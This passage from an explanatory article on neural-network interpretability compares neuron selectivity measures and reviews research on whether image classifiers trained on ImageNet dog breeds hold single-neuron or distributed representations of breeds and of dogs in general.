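mean selectivity = (μ(pug) − μ(rest)) / (μ(pug) + μ(rest))

It is 1 if only pugs activate the neuron and 0 if the two averages are equal.

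Precision is the share of pugs among the photographs that activate the neuron most, say the top 60. In 2015 Zhou and colleagues counted a neuron as an "object detector" if its precision was above 0.75.

Recall at perfect precision is stricter. Rank all the photographs by activation, and count the pugs that come before the first photograph of anything else:

recall at perfect precision = (pugs ranked above every other photograph) / (all pugs)

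A score of 1 means that every photograph of a pug activates the neuron more than any photograph without one, which is a local code in the strictest sense.

Informedness treats the neuron as a yes-or-no test with a threshold. Recall is then the share of pugs above the threshold, and specificity is the share of other photographs below it:

informedness = recall + specificity − 1

Researchers usually report the highest value that any threshold gives.

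Neuroscientists often use a measure of sparseness named after Alessandro Treves and Edmund Rolls. If rᵢ is the neuron's average response to the i-th of n classes,

sparseness = (Σrᵢ / n)² / (Σrᵢ² / n)

This is 1 if the neuron responds equally to every class and 1/n if it responds to only one. Some researchers subtract the result from 1, so that a high value means a selective neuron. The formula treats all classes alike, so it can show that a neuron is narrowly tuned, but not to which classes.

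These measures can give very different results for the same neuron. Across ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, a neuron could have an activation of 1 for all 50 pugs and a random 10% of the other photographs, and 0 for the rest. Its mean selectivity would be (1 − 0.1)/(1 + 0.1) = 0.82, which suggests that it detects pugs. But it would also activate for 4,995 of the 49,950 other photographs, so only 50 of the 5,045 photographs that activate it would show pugs, a precision of about 1%.

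The table compares this neuron with three other invented ones. Precision is calculated from the top 50 photographs so that a perfect pug neuron can reach 1. Ties are broken at random.

| Invented neuron | Mean selectivity | Precision | Recall at perfect precision | Best informedness | Treves-Rolls sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for every pug, 0 for the rest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 1 for every pug and 10% of the rest | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.93 |
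| 1 for every pug, 0.9 for the rest | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 for a single pug, 0 for the rest | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.001 |

The third neuron separates pugs from everything else without error, yet its mean selectivity is close to zero. The fourth has perfect mean selectivity even though it misses 49 pugs out of 50. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) use invented cases much like these two to criticise mean selectivity.

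These measures can make a general dog neuron look selective for one breed, because a response to a bulldog counts against a neuron's pug score as much as a response to a teapot. A neuron with an activation of 1 for all 5,900 dogs in the validation set and 0 for everything else couldn't tell a pug from a greyhound. Yet its mean selectivity would be 0.79 and its informedness 0.88 for pugs, and for each of the other 117 breeds. A researcher who recorded only the highest-scoring class would list it as fairly selective for one breed. The researcher could catch the mistake by checking the second-highest class, which would have the same scores, or by counting all the breeds as a single class, which would raise every measure except sparseness to 1.

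### Object detectors in AlexNet

Gale and colleagues applied several of these measures to AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through it and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They examined 233 neurons in conv5, the last convolutional layer, 2,738 in fc6 and 2,239 in fc7. Layers fc6 and fc7 are fully connected, so each of their neurons takes input from the whole image and gives one activation per photograph instead of a map.

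No neuron in the sample was local in the strict sense, although many looked like detectors when measured by precision or mean selectivity. In fc7, 14 neurons had a precision above 0.9, and 1,487 had a mean selectivity above 0.9. The highest recall at perfect precision was 0.08, for a neuron that preferred monarch butterflies. At least one photograph of something else activated that neuron more strongly than 92% of the monarch photographs did.

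Another monarch neuron, fc6.1199, has a precision of 0.98, because 59 of the 60 photographs that activate it most are monarchs. But those 59 are only 5% of the 1,241 monarchs that the network classified correctly. The rest are spread over the whole range of activations, and 72 don't activate the neuron at all. Gale and colleagues conclude that the neuron responds to some unknown feature that is more common in monarchs than in other classes.

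The neuron with the best informedness, 0.91, also preferred monarchs. Gale and colleagues report that more than 99% of the photographs above its best threshold showed something else. Their own counts imply at most about 98%, but the difference hardly matters. Only about one in 580 of the photographs shows a monarch, so even a test that wrongly accepts just 9% of the others lets in about 65,000 photographs of other things. With 1000 classes, nearly any single neuron will fail if judged by how many of the photographs above its threshold show its preferred class, but it may still provide useful evidence.

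Gale and colleagues generated images that strongly activate each neuron and asked people whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of the participants said yes for only 4.3% of the neurons in conv5. One of these was conv5.183, which they called "dogs". The photograph that activated it most was of a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest mean selectivity was "monitor", as in a computer screen. The neuron may respond to dogs in general, which the class-by-class measures handle poorly, or it may respond to dogs and, more weakly, to screens. Pooling all the breeds and computing the same scores for "dog" would help to decide between these explanations, but Gale and colleagues report no such test.

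ImageNet divides buses into school buses, trolleybuses and minibuses, but one test pooled all three. In a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, the neuron ranked as the best bus detector by Network Dissection had an average activation more than three times as high for buses as for other photographs, but its precision rounded to 0.00. Pooling subcategories therefore doesn't guarantee a precise detector for the broader concept.

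The measures also often fail to identify one preferred class. In fc7, the average neuron had a mean selectivity of 0.848 for its highest class and 0.831 for its second highest. For one neuron, the top two classes were "maypole" and "chainsaw", while the class with the highest precision was "orangutan". Many neurons in these layers have zero activation for most photographs, so the average activation outside any one class is small, which raises mean selectivity for several classes at once.

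Gale and colleagues accept that how selective a neuron must be to count as an object detector is partly a matter of definition. Their results rule out strict one-class neurons in the part of AlexNet they sampled (about 90% of conv5 and roughly 60% of fc6 and fc7), but not broadly tuned breed neurons. Such a neuron should have high precision for one breed, many weaker responses to other dogs, and poor recall at perfect precision.

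### Selectivity in earlier and later layers

Two surveys of VGG networks, a family of convolutional networks from 2014, found that neurons become more selective with depth. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* gives each neuron a score based on its top 100 photographs:

class selectivity = (N − M) / (N − 1)

Here N is the number of photographs and M is the number of different classes among them. In the third convolutional layer of the network VGG-M, about 5% of the neurons were quite class-selective. In the fifth layer, more than half scored above 0.6, which means their top photographs came from at most 40 classes. For about 20%, the photographs came from fewer than 20 classes. The dog-face neurons mentioned in the paper are in the fifth layer.

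This score is also low for a neuron that responds to many breeds, even if it responds only to dogs. If the top 100 photographs of a perfect generic dog neuron were drawn evenly at random from 118 breeds, they would include about 68 of them, and the neuron would score only about 0.33. A neuron that responded to random photographs would score about 0.05. The paper partly addresses this problem by also showing which broader WordNet categories the photographs share, which could reveal a neuron for dogs in general.

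Sadeghi (2018), in *Conceptual Content in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, also counted the classes among each neuron's top 100 photographs, but in VGG16, which has 13 convolutional layers. Two breeds of terrier again count as separate classes. Sadeghi called a neuron single-faceted if its photographs were concentrated in a few classes and multi-faceted if they were spread over many. Later layers had more single-faceted neurons and fewer multi-faceted ones. Neurons within a later layer also differed more from one another in the classes they preferred.

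The surveys and the AlexNet results are compatible because they measure different parts of a neuron's response. In deeper layers, a neuron's strongest responses can come from fewer classes while its weaker ones still come from many. In the AlexNet data, precision correlated strongly and negatively (−0.68) with the number of classes among a neuron's top 100 photographs, but only weakly and positively (0.15) with informedness. Surveys of top photographs therefore come closer to measuring precision than how well a neuron identifies a class.

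Hidden neurons near the output can also combine very different things. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes an image that strongly activates a neuron in a fully connected layer and looks like a cross between a yellow dog and a bathtub. The program that generated the image often produced the same hybrid from different starting points, so an unlucky starting point doesn't explain the hybrid.

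Experiments with much smaller networks suggest why strictly local neurons, which separate one class perfectly from all the others, might be rare just before the output. In *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018) trained networks with one hidden layer to sort artificial 500-bit patterns into ten classes. Usually between 0 and 10% of the hidden neurons were strictly local. There were far fewer when the output had one neuron per class, as in an ImageNet classifier, than when each class had a distributed output pattern. The researchers therefore suggest that strictly local neurons are more likely in the middle and higher layers of a deep network than in the last hidden layer.

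Strictly local neurons also appeared only when members of a class had enough in common. Each class had its own block of bits set to 1, and when the researchers randomly switched off about 40% of that block in each pattern, the local neurons disappeared. If the same holds for photographs, a breed with one distinctive, constant feature would be more likely to get its own neuron than a breed that varies in coat and colour. But these networks were tiny and used artificial data, so this is only a hypothesis about dogs.

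### How many neurons does "dog" need?

Combining neurons that are each weak evidence for a breed can give strong evidence. Suppose four neurons like the pug neuron above each have an activation of 1 for every pug and for an independently chosen random 10% of the other photographs. All four are active together for the 50 pugs and for only about five other photographs, since 49,950 × 0.1⁴ ≈ 5. Precision rises from 1% to about 91%. The gain would be smaller with real neurons, because when one pug neuron mistakenly responds to bulldogs, others are likely to do so too.

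In *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014) measured how many neurons it takes to recognize a class in an AlexNet network. They used PASCAL VOC, a dataset whose 20 classes include "dog" but no breeds. For each photographed object, they took the maximum activation of each of the 256 neurons in conv5.

They first looked for grandmother cells, which they defined as neurons that respond strongly to every member of a class and to nothing else. They scored each neuron by average precision. To calculate this for dogs, one ranks the pictures from highest to lowest activation. At each dog in the list, one works out what share of the pictures so far are dogs, then averages these shares. By this measure, they found neurons resembling grandmother cells for only a few classes, such as bicycles, people, cars and cats. They do not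 name dogs as an example.

They then trained a linear classifier for each class on all 256 neurons and ranked the neurons by the size of their weights. Finally they trained new classifiers on only the top neuron, the top two, the top three and so on, and recorded how many it took to reach 50% and 90% of the full classifier's average precision. The figures for animals in the network trained on ImageNet are:

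| Class | Neurons for 50% | Neurons for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2 | 20 |
| Dog | 2 | 30 |
| Horse | 10 | 45 |
| Sheep | 20 | 50 |
| Bird | 15 | 80 |
| Cow | 15 | 100 |

The test had no breed labels, but its result for dogs still allows an inference about breeds. Two neurons that each responded to a single breed, such as beagles, would miss nearly all the dogs in a varied collection. Since two neurons reached half of the full performance, at least one of them must respond to many kinds of dog. Reaching 90% took 30 neurons, which suggests that those two still miss or confuse many dogs. The other 28 could be tuned to particular breeds, to body parts or to things that resemble dogs, but the experiment can't show which.

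The number of dog breed categories in ImageNet doesn't seem to explain why recognizing dogs takes so few neurons. Cats take even fewer, with only a handful of categories. People have almost no categories, yet they take one neuron for 50% and 15 for 90%.

These counts are also rough. The researchers tried only certain numbers of neurons, such as 25, 30 and 35, and chose neurons by their weights in the full classifier, so a better selection might need fewer. After further training on PASCAL, the dog class needed slightly more neurons in conv5 (3 and 35), although most classes needed the same number or fewer. In fc7, the dog counts fell from 2 and 35 to 1 and 18, so training with a generic "dog" label seems to concentrate the concept in fewer fc7 neurons.

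Agrawal and colleagues also listed the 50 most useful conv5 neurons for each of 20 classes and compared the lists in pairs. They found little overlap, although related classes were more likely to share neurons, and took this as further evidence of a distributed code. Low overlap by itself suggests the opposite, since in a distributed code each neuron helps to represent several things. Their conclusion has better support in the total length of the lists, which have 1,000 entries for only 256 neurons, so the average neuron is on about four lists.

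They also found that the strength of the responses mattered little. When they replaced every positive activation with 1, average precision on PASCAL fell from 65.6% to 60.8% using conv5 and only from 74.1% to 73.7% using fc7. So for PASCAL's 20 broad classes, most of the information lies in which neurons are active. Strength may matter more for distinguishing breeds, because a beagle and a golden retriever can activate the same neurons in a broadly tuned family and differ only in how strongly.

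### Reading a concept from one neuron or several

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, extended the comparison to more than a thousand concepts. They used Broden, the collection of labelled images behind Network Dissection, and mainly studied AlexNet. In one task, a classifier had to decide whether an image contained a concept. In the other, it had to mark the concept's position. For the second task, they set a threshold Tₖ for the activation Aₖ of each neuron k, as in Network Dissection. They then learned a weight wₖ for each neuron and predicted

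probability of "dog" at a position = σ(Σ wₖ · [Aₖ > Tₖ])

The bracket is 1 if the activation exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

In conv5, the learned combination did at least as well as the best single neuron for 88.1% of concepts when detecting whether the concept was present, and for 75.7% when marking its position. Combinations are expected to do better because a single neuron is a special case of a combination, so the size of the gain is more informative than its direction. For networks trained with labels, combinations were on average about two to four times as good at marking positions. Many of the exceptions came from having too few examples. Of the 133 concepts for which the combination was worse at detecting presence, 103 had at most 20 positive training images.

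As in the study by Agrawal and colleagues, a modest number of neurons was enough for most purposes. Performance at marking the position of objects peaked with the top 16 neurons in conv5. Performance at detecting whether a concept was present levelled off by about 50 neurons for most kinds of concept.

In many images containing a dog, the region marked by the best single dog neuron didn't overlap the dog at all, often because the neuron's activation never reached the threshold. Fong and Vedaldi ranked the remaining images from worst to best and looked at one from each tenth of the range. The combination of neurons marked the dog recognisably in most of them, even near the bottom, while the single neuron's marks made sense only nearer the top.

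Concepts also often shared neurons. Neuron 66 in conv5 responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, so it covers something broader than one species but narrower than animals in general. Fong and Vedaldi also compared concepts by the angle between their lists of neuron weights. A similarity of 1 means the weights are in identical proportions, and 0 means they are unrelated. For marking a concept's position, the closest concepts to "dog" were cat (0.81), horse (0.73), muzzle (0.73), ear (0.72) and tail (0.72). For detecting its presence, they were muzzle (0.73), paw (0.65) and tail (0.52).

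These neighbours are better explained by a combination of attributes than by a dedicated dog neuron. The classifier for "dog" seems to use much the same neurons as the classifiers for muzzles and paws. This overlap could also arise because muzzles and paws in Broden often belong to dogs, so the classifiers for those parts may have learned to detect the whole animal. A linear probe can detect dogs by adding up the outputs of breed neurons, but the study can't show whether the weights for "dog" do this, because Broden has no breed labels.

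Single neurons are still somewhat informative in these results. For 82% of concepts in conv5, neurons that marked the concept better alone also tended to get larger weights in the combination. A neuron that Network Dissection labels "dog" is therefore usually one of several that contribute to the dog pattern.

### Is a neuron better than a random direction?

If concepts depend on combinations of neurons, single neurons might not be special. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared the images that most activated single neurons with the images that scored highest on random weighted combinations of neurons. In both AlexNet and a network trained on handwritten digits, the images for a random combination seemed to have as much in common as those for a single neuron. The researchers concluded that meaning belongs to the whole space of activations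 and not to individual neurons.

Bau and colleagues tested the same idea with Network Dissection and got the opposite result. They took conv5 of an AlexNet trained on places and rotated its axes, so that each new "neuron" was a mixture of the old ones. A small example with two neurons shows what a rotation does. Suppose a dog gives activations (1, 0) and a car gives (0, 1), and rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

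r₁ = 0.71a₁ + 0.71a₂

r₂ = −0.71a₁ + 0.71a₂

After the rotation, the dog gives (0.71, −0.71) and the car gives (0.71, 0.71). The first new axis, r₁, responds equally to both, so it can't distinguish them on its own. The rotation loses no information, because a later layer can recover the old dog neuron's value as 0.71r₁ − 0.71r₂. Undoing the rotation before the next layer leaves the network's answers unchanged.

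The rotation destroyed much of the layer's interpretability, as Zhou and colleagues also report in the longer account of the method. Fewer distinct concepts matched a single axis, even though the network could still classify just as well. If all directions were equally meaningful, about as many concepts would have matched after the rotation as before. Neurons in this layer therefore match human concepts better than random directions do.

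Both findings can be true because Szegedy and colleagues used a test that is much easier for a direction to pass. They judged a few top images by eye, whereas Network Dissection compares a direction's activations with labelled regions.

A random direction can pass a test based on its top photographs because photographs of the same class tend to have similar activations, and so get similar scores along any direction. With 1000 classes, some class will score far above average by chance. If the classes' average scores follow a bell curve, the highest will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. If that class is the pug, the top photographs will be mostly pugs, perhaps with some bulldogs, and the direction will look like a detector for flat-faced dogs. The resemblance disappears further down the list. Top photographs are unreliable evidence of breed tuning for the same reason.

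One plausible reason neurons match concepts better than random directions is that a network applies the max(0, …) step to each neuron separately. Rotating the axes before this step would change the result, so training can use individual neurons in a way it can't use arbitrary mixtures of them. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) accepts that neurons match concepts better than random directions and examines the separate question of whether such neurons matter to the network's answers.

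It is also easy to do better than a random direction, because nearly all directions in a layer with 256 neurons are almost at right angles to any given concept. The typical similarity between two random directions is about 1/√256, or 0.06. Net2Vec searched for a good direction for each concept and usually found one that did better than any single neuron. For "dog" in AlexNet, the evidence therefore indicates that a learned combination does better than the best neuron, which does better than a typical random direction. It is less certain whether the same order holds for breeds.

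### What people can recognise in neurons and directions

More recent studies ask people to judge neurons and directions under controlled conditions. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Local vs Distributed Representations*, compared the two in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, using 15,720 responses from a pool of 560 participants. They chose 80 neurons from 43 layers. For each neuron they took the 300 photographs that activated it most and approximated the layer's activations as sums of ten patterns, none of which could have negative values:

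A ≈ Z Dᵀ

Each row of A contains the activations for one image. The columns of D are the ten patterns, which serve as directions, and Z records how much of each pattern an image contains. If a neuron responded to both dogs and cars, this method might find one pattern for the dogs and another for the cars. The researchers then kept the direction that was strongest in the largest number of the 300 photographs.

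Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or direction and nine that hardly activated it, then chose which of two new images belonged with the first nine. They did significantly better with directions than with neurons. The advantage was greatest in the deepest layers, which matter most for breeds and are where the surveys of top photographs had found the most selective neurons.

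The comparison somewhat favours directions. Each neuron appeared with all its mixed responses, while each direction was the most common of ten components drawn from that neuron's strongest images. The other nine might have been harder to recognise. Each direction is distributed in the sense that it spreads over many neurons, but the method aims for directions that each stand for one visual pattern, which makes the code local relative to the directions. The participants' success therefore supports looking for meaningful axes other than neurons, but it doesn't imply that people can easily read patterns in which every element helps represent many things.

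In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in the type of test that the 2024 study had adapted. They replaced the strongly activating images with images from the middle of the neuron's range, which should have given participants almost no information. Guessing would give 50% correct answers, but participants got 60.0% right for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer (ViT-B/32), apparently by working out what the neuron did not respond to. After the researchers adjusted for these baselines, the transformer scored as more interpretable than the ResNet, reversing an earlier ranking.

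This makes accuracy in the older test hard to compare between networks. This is less of a problem for the 2024 comparison, because both conditions came from the same network and it included a partial correction for a possible bias. But elimination could still have helped more in one condition than in the other.

The 2026 study used two tasks without that shortcut. Participants saw the images that activated a feature most strongly, with maps showing where it was active. They then either clicked where they expected it to be active in a new image or described it in their own words. The features came from sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as sums of a few learned directions, so the study didn't test neurons. It covered six vision transformers and analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 participants.

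ViT-B, a transformer trained with labels, scored 86 out of 100 on the clicking task, where chance is 50. Four models of similar size, trained on broader data without ordinary class labels, scored between 71 and 80. Of these, CLIP and SigLIP learn from images paired with text, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn from images alone. Participants also agreed more closely when describing ViT-B's features. Networks therefore still differ in how easy they are to understand when learned directions are used instead of neurons, and the newer, more capable models were not easier than ViT-B.

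Participants' confidence wasn't a good guide either. They were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features, which had the lowest score on the clicking task and the least agreement between descriptions. This is a reason to be cautious about any claim based on images looking alike, including the original claim about random directions.

The study also found that models had more interpretable features when their activations were confined to small regions and when their representations matched people's broad categories. Matching people's finer judgements of similarity didn't make the same difference. This might mean that a feature for "dog" is easier to recognise than one for a breed, but the study wasn't designed to test that. Its images came from 559 broader groups of ImageNet's 1000 classes, one image per group, so breeds probably accounted for few of the trials. Describing a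 breed feature would also depend on how much participants knew about dogs, since someone who has never heard of a Norwich terrier could click on the right part of the picture and still write only "small brown dog".

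## Does a classifier trained on breeds represent dogs in general?

ImageNet has no label for dogs in general, but recognising dogs still lowers a network's training loss, even before the network can tell breeds apart. The usual loss for a photograph is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. An untrained network gives each of the 1000 labels about the same probability, so its loss is about 6.9. If it learned to recognise dogs but not breeds, it could divide its probability evenly among the 118 breeds, and its loss on dog photographs would fall to about 4.8.

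This reward shrinks once the network knows the breeds well. The last layer gives each class a score z and turns the scores into probabilities:

p(beagle) = exp(z(beagle)) / (sum of exp(z) over all classes)

A generic dog representation might add 3 to the score of every breed, which would multiply the odds of "beagle" against "teapot" by about 20 but leave the odds of "beagle" against "pug" unchanged. This helps little if the network already has an excellent detector for each breed. A network might therefore learn a generic representation early in training, but the representation may fade as the breed detectors improve.

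### A shared part and a breed part

The question becomes more precise if we split each breed's average activations into two parts. Let μ(b) be the list of average activations for breed b, measured from the layer's average for photographs without dogs. With N breeds,

μ(b) = d + e(b), where d = (μ(1) + … + μ(N)) / N

The shared dog part, d, is what the breeds have in common. The breed part, e(b), is how breed b differs from d, and the breed parts add up to zero.

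Consider a pure breed family, with one neuron per breed that has activation s for its own breed and 0 for everything else. Averaging over breeds gives each neuron s/N, so the length of the shared part is

√(N · (s/N)²) = s/√N

For a given breed, one neuron differs from this average by s(1 − 1/N) and the other N − 1 neurons differ by −s/N. The length of the breed part is therefore

√(s²(1 − 1/N)² + (N − 1)s²/N²) = s√(1 − 1/N)

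For N = 118 or 120, these lengths are about 0.09s and 0.996s, so the shared part is about a tenth as long as the breed part.

Adding one neuron that has activation s for every breed lengthens the shared part to about 1.00s and leaves the breed part unchanged. This raises the similarity between two breeds that had nothing in common from 0 to 0.5, where 1 means that their activations are in identical proportions.

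A long shared part doesn't require a generic neuron, though. In the invented table for a broadly tuned family, with four dogs and a cat, the shared part has a length of 0.76 when measured from the cat's activations, and the breed parts have lengths between 0.40 and 0.65. A pure family of four would have a shared part of length 0.5 and breed parts of length 0.87. Measuring d therefore shows how much the breeds have in common across the whole layer, but not whether one neuron or many carry it.

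### Reading "dog" from breed neurons

Adding up the activations of a pure breed family recovers "dog", as in the earlier table, but it also adds up their noise. Suppose each activation has independent random noise with standard deviation σ. The variances add, so the noise in the sum has standard deviation σ√N, while the signal is still s.

With 118 breeds and σ = 0.1s, the noise in the sum is about 1.09s, larger than the signal. A threshold halfway between 0 and s would misclassify about 32% of dogs and the same share of other photographs. One generic neuron with signal s and noise σ would misclassify about three photographs in ten million. Spreading "dog" over k generic neurons would reduce errors further, because their sum has signal ks and noise σ√k. If the breed neurons share noise, so that every pair has a correlation of just 0.1, the noise in their sum rises from about 11σ to 39σ.

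A network can avoid much of this noise by discarding small activations before adding them. If each breed neuron subtracts s/2 from its activation and replaces negative results with zero, noise alone activates at least one of the 118 neurons in only about one photograph in 30,000. Taking the largest activation instead of the sum has a similar effect, because the largest of N independent noise values grows only roughly as σ√(2 ln N), which is about 3σ here.

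Thresholds can discard useful evidence when the breed is unclear. A mongrel might activate ten breed neurons at 0.3s each. The plain sum would be 3s, which is strong evidence of a dog, but thresholds of s/2 would remove all ten activations. Generic neurons or a shared direction would keep this evidence, so a network can benefit from having them as well as breed neurons.

### Broad groups come first

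Confusion between breeds is the simplest sign of shared structure. In *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017) counted how often ImageNet classifiers mistook each class for another. When they arranged the counts in a table with the classes ordered by similarity, more than 98% of the errors fell into two blocks, one for natural objects and one for artefacts, with smaller blocks inside them. AlexNet could separate dogs from other classes but often confused types of dog with one another.

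They also trained a linear classifier on the activations of each layer. Early layers separated the broadest groups almost as well as the output did, while finer groups needed deeper layers. Broad groups also emerged first during training. After one pass through the training photographs, AlexNet largely separated natural objects from artefacts, and subgroups emerged during the second pass. These results concern whole layers, and a linear probe may detect a group only by combining signals for its individual members. A stricter test would train the probe on some breeds and try it on others.

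Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025), in *Hypernym Bias*, found the same order in newer designs, including a vision transformer. They replaced each predicted class with the broader WordNet category above it and tracked accuracy through training. Accuracy on broad categories approached its final level early, while accuracy on individual classes was still far from its final level. Accuracy on random groups of the same sizes improved no faster than accuracy on individual classes, so having fewer possible answers doesn't explain the difference. Malashin and colleagues suggest that networks learn broad categories first because members of a category share frequent features, and the neurons that detect those features are activated more often and so train faster. Their measurements cover only the networks' answers and the features as a whole, not individual neurons.

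*The Loss Kernel* (2025) reports a similar pattern in InceptionV1, the network with the well-studied dog-head neurons. Its method sorts photographs into groups that mirror the main branches of WordNet, and early checkpoints already separate the broad groups. This is also evidence about the network as a whole.

Some of the early separation may come from the background rather than the animals' bodies. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, erased the labelled object from ImageNet photographs and filled the gap with background. Six representative networks still classified the missing object correctly 13.3% of the time on average, against 0.1% for random guessing. About a quarter of their wrong answers were among the 25 classes most similar to the correct one. A direction that separates dog photographs from others may therefore partly detect lawns, sofas and leads. The shared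 part d includes any such background because it averages whole photographs.

### Does the shared part survive training?

Long training could in principle remove most of what the breeds have in common. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) describes a regular arrangement that networks approach when training continues after they classify every training photograph correctly. Just before the output, the activations for photographs of the same class converge towards a single point. The points for the different classes are all equally far from their average, and the angle between any two, measured from that average, is the same. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) adds that the output weights for each class line up with that class's point.

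With 1000 classes, the similarity between any two points would be −1/999, so a beagle would be no closer to a pug than to a teapot. The average of the 118 breed points would have about 0.09 times the length of a single point, and each breed's difference from that average would have about 0.996 times that length. The classifier would represent "dog" only as the sum of its breeds. The pure breed family has the same proportions, although here the 118 directions needn't be single neurons.

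Malashin and colleagues describe the last phase of training as removing relationships between classes from the features. They also note that researchers observe full collapse only when accuracy on a balanced training set reaches 100%, so a classifier that stops training earlier can keep some of those relationships.

Current classifiers do seem to keep some. Bersch and colleagues compared the output weights for every pair of classes in ten pretrained networks, five of them vision transformers and five convolutional. For classes i and j with weight lists u(i) and u(j), they calculated

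dissimilarity = 1 − (u(i) · u(j)) / (length of u(i) × length of u(j))

Related classes lay close together. The nearest neighbours of "hen", for example, were birds, and similar broad groups appeared in each network separately. Under complete collapse, every pair of classes would have been equally dissimilar. However, the researchers rescaled each network's values to a common spread before averaging them, which would make even a faint pattern easy to see. The result shows which classes are closest, but not how large the component shared by the dog breeds is. It also concerns combinations of neurons, not single neurons.

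*Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023) created the mismatch between labels and content directly. It randomly split each of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, into two labels. A network trained on the twenty labels had to treat half the dogs as one class and half as another. Early in training, the activations formed ten clusters, one per original class. By the end, the activations had separated by label, but the two halves of a class were still closer to each other than to other classes.

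This supports the idea that visual resemblance produces a shared part even when the labels don't require it. But the two halves had no visible difference, so the network could separate them only by memorising photographs. Real breeds differ in ways that a network can learn, which could leave less of the shared part by the end of training. Like the other work on collapse, the experiment measured distances between whole patterns, not the tuning of neurons.

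A representation may also contain a broad category that has little influence on its overall structure. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, divided ImageNet into four broad classes by splitting an AlexNet's representation at the median of each of its two main directions of variation. They trained a similar network from scratch on those four labels. When each network's main directions were plotted, the four groups overlapped in the original network, which was trained on 1000 classes, but occupied separate regions in the new one. Mehta and Bonner conclude that the broad classes were present in the original network but didn't organise its representation.

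Some overlap was likely, because a median cut splits the photographs at their midpoint rather than at a natural gap. A second comparison, which doesn't depend on that plot, used similarities derived from about 4.7 million trials in which people judged which of three objects was the odd one out. Networks trained on as few as eight broad classes matched these similarities better than a network trained on all 1000, and better than CLIP and DINOv3. Networks trained on fine labels therefore seem to give broad categories less weight than people do. However, the eight classes divided up all of ImageNet and were much broader than "dog", and the comparison covered only distributed patterns.

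### Coarse labels and fine labels

If breeds share part of their representation because they look alike, a network trained with the label "dog" instead of breed names should still retain some information about breeds. *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?* (Huh, Agrawal and Efros, 2016) merged ImageNet's classes into 127 broader ones and trained an AlexNet on those. It then tested whether each photograph's nearest neighbours in the network's activations came from the same original class. Accuracy was only about 15% lower than for an AlexNet trained on all 1000 classes.

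Yang and colleagues obtained an even clearer result by merging classes in pairs regardless of meaning, so that dogs, for instance, shared a label with aeroplanes. The activations of a ResNet-18 trained on the five merged labels formed five clusters, as neural collapse predicts, but each contained two smaller ones. The researchers recovered ten classes by clustering alone, trained a linear classifier on them, and reached more than 93% accuracy on new photographs from the original ten classes. The smaller clusters were still visible after 1,000 passes through the training data.

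Breeds, however, are harder to tell apart than aeroplanes and dogs. When Yang and colleagues used the 20 natural groups of CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, as training labels, less of the fine structure remained. Bicycles and motorcycles overlapped, though both stayed separate from buses, and crabs overlapped with lobsters. A network trained on a single "dog" label might likewise separate huskies from pugs but merge Norfolk and Norwich terriers. The network's design also matters, since the hidden structure appeared in ResNet and DenseNet networks but not in VGG.

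Evidence in the opposite direction, from fine labels to broad categories, is closer to the case of ImageNet's breeds. Huh and colleagues compared their AlexNet's accuracy on a broad class with its average accuracy on the members of that class. If the network often confuses one mammal with another but seldom with a non-mammal, its accuracy on the broad class is much higher. The gap was large for mammals, birds and fruit, whose members look alike, and small for tools and home appliances. Dogs share a body plan, so the gap should be large for them too.

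This gap reflects how often the network confuses one breed with another more than how well it represents dogs in general. A network that identified the breed correctly 60% of the time and recognised a dog 95% of the time would have a gap of 35 points. A network with 95% for breeds and 99% for dogs would have a gap of only 4 points, even though it recognised dogs better. The measure also uses only the network's final answers, so it can't be used to tell whether any hidden neuron responds to dogs in general.

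Huh and colleagues also tested whether related classes help each other. They divided the 1000 classes randomly in two and trained one network on one half and another on all the classes. They then retrained only the last layer of the second network on the first network's half. The network trained on all the classes did better. When they instead separated living things from mostly inanimate objects, the extra classes made the results worse. A random division puts different breeds on both sides, and they give learning about huskies from poodles as an example of the benefit. One would expect these results if breeds share features, although the experiment didn't isolate dogs or examine single neurons.

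A network can even learn a broad category better from fine labels than from broad ones. *Understanding the Impact of Label Granularity on CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) found that networks trained on fine labels almost always did better on coarse classes than networks trained on the coarse labels. In some tasks, including telling fruit from vegetables in ImageNet, they did so with less than 40% of the training data. *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024) found that pretraining on the finest labels in the larger ImageNet21k prepared networks for the standard 1000 ImageNet classes better than pretraining on broader labels.

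None of this requires a hidden representation of "dog". *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025) describes turning a fine classifier into a coarse one by adding up the output probabilities within each broad class. If a network gives "beagle" 0.3, "basset" 0.3 and "teapot" 0.4, the most probable single class is "teapot", but the total for dogs is 0.6. The addition happens after the last layer, so a network with breed detectors but no general dog detector could do well on the coarse task.

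### Neurons that serve several levels

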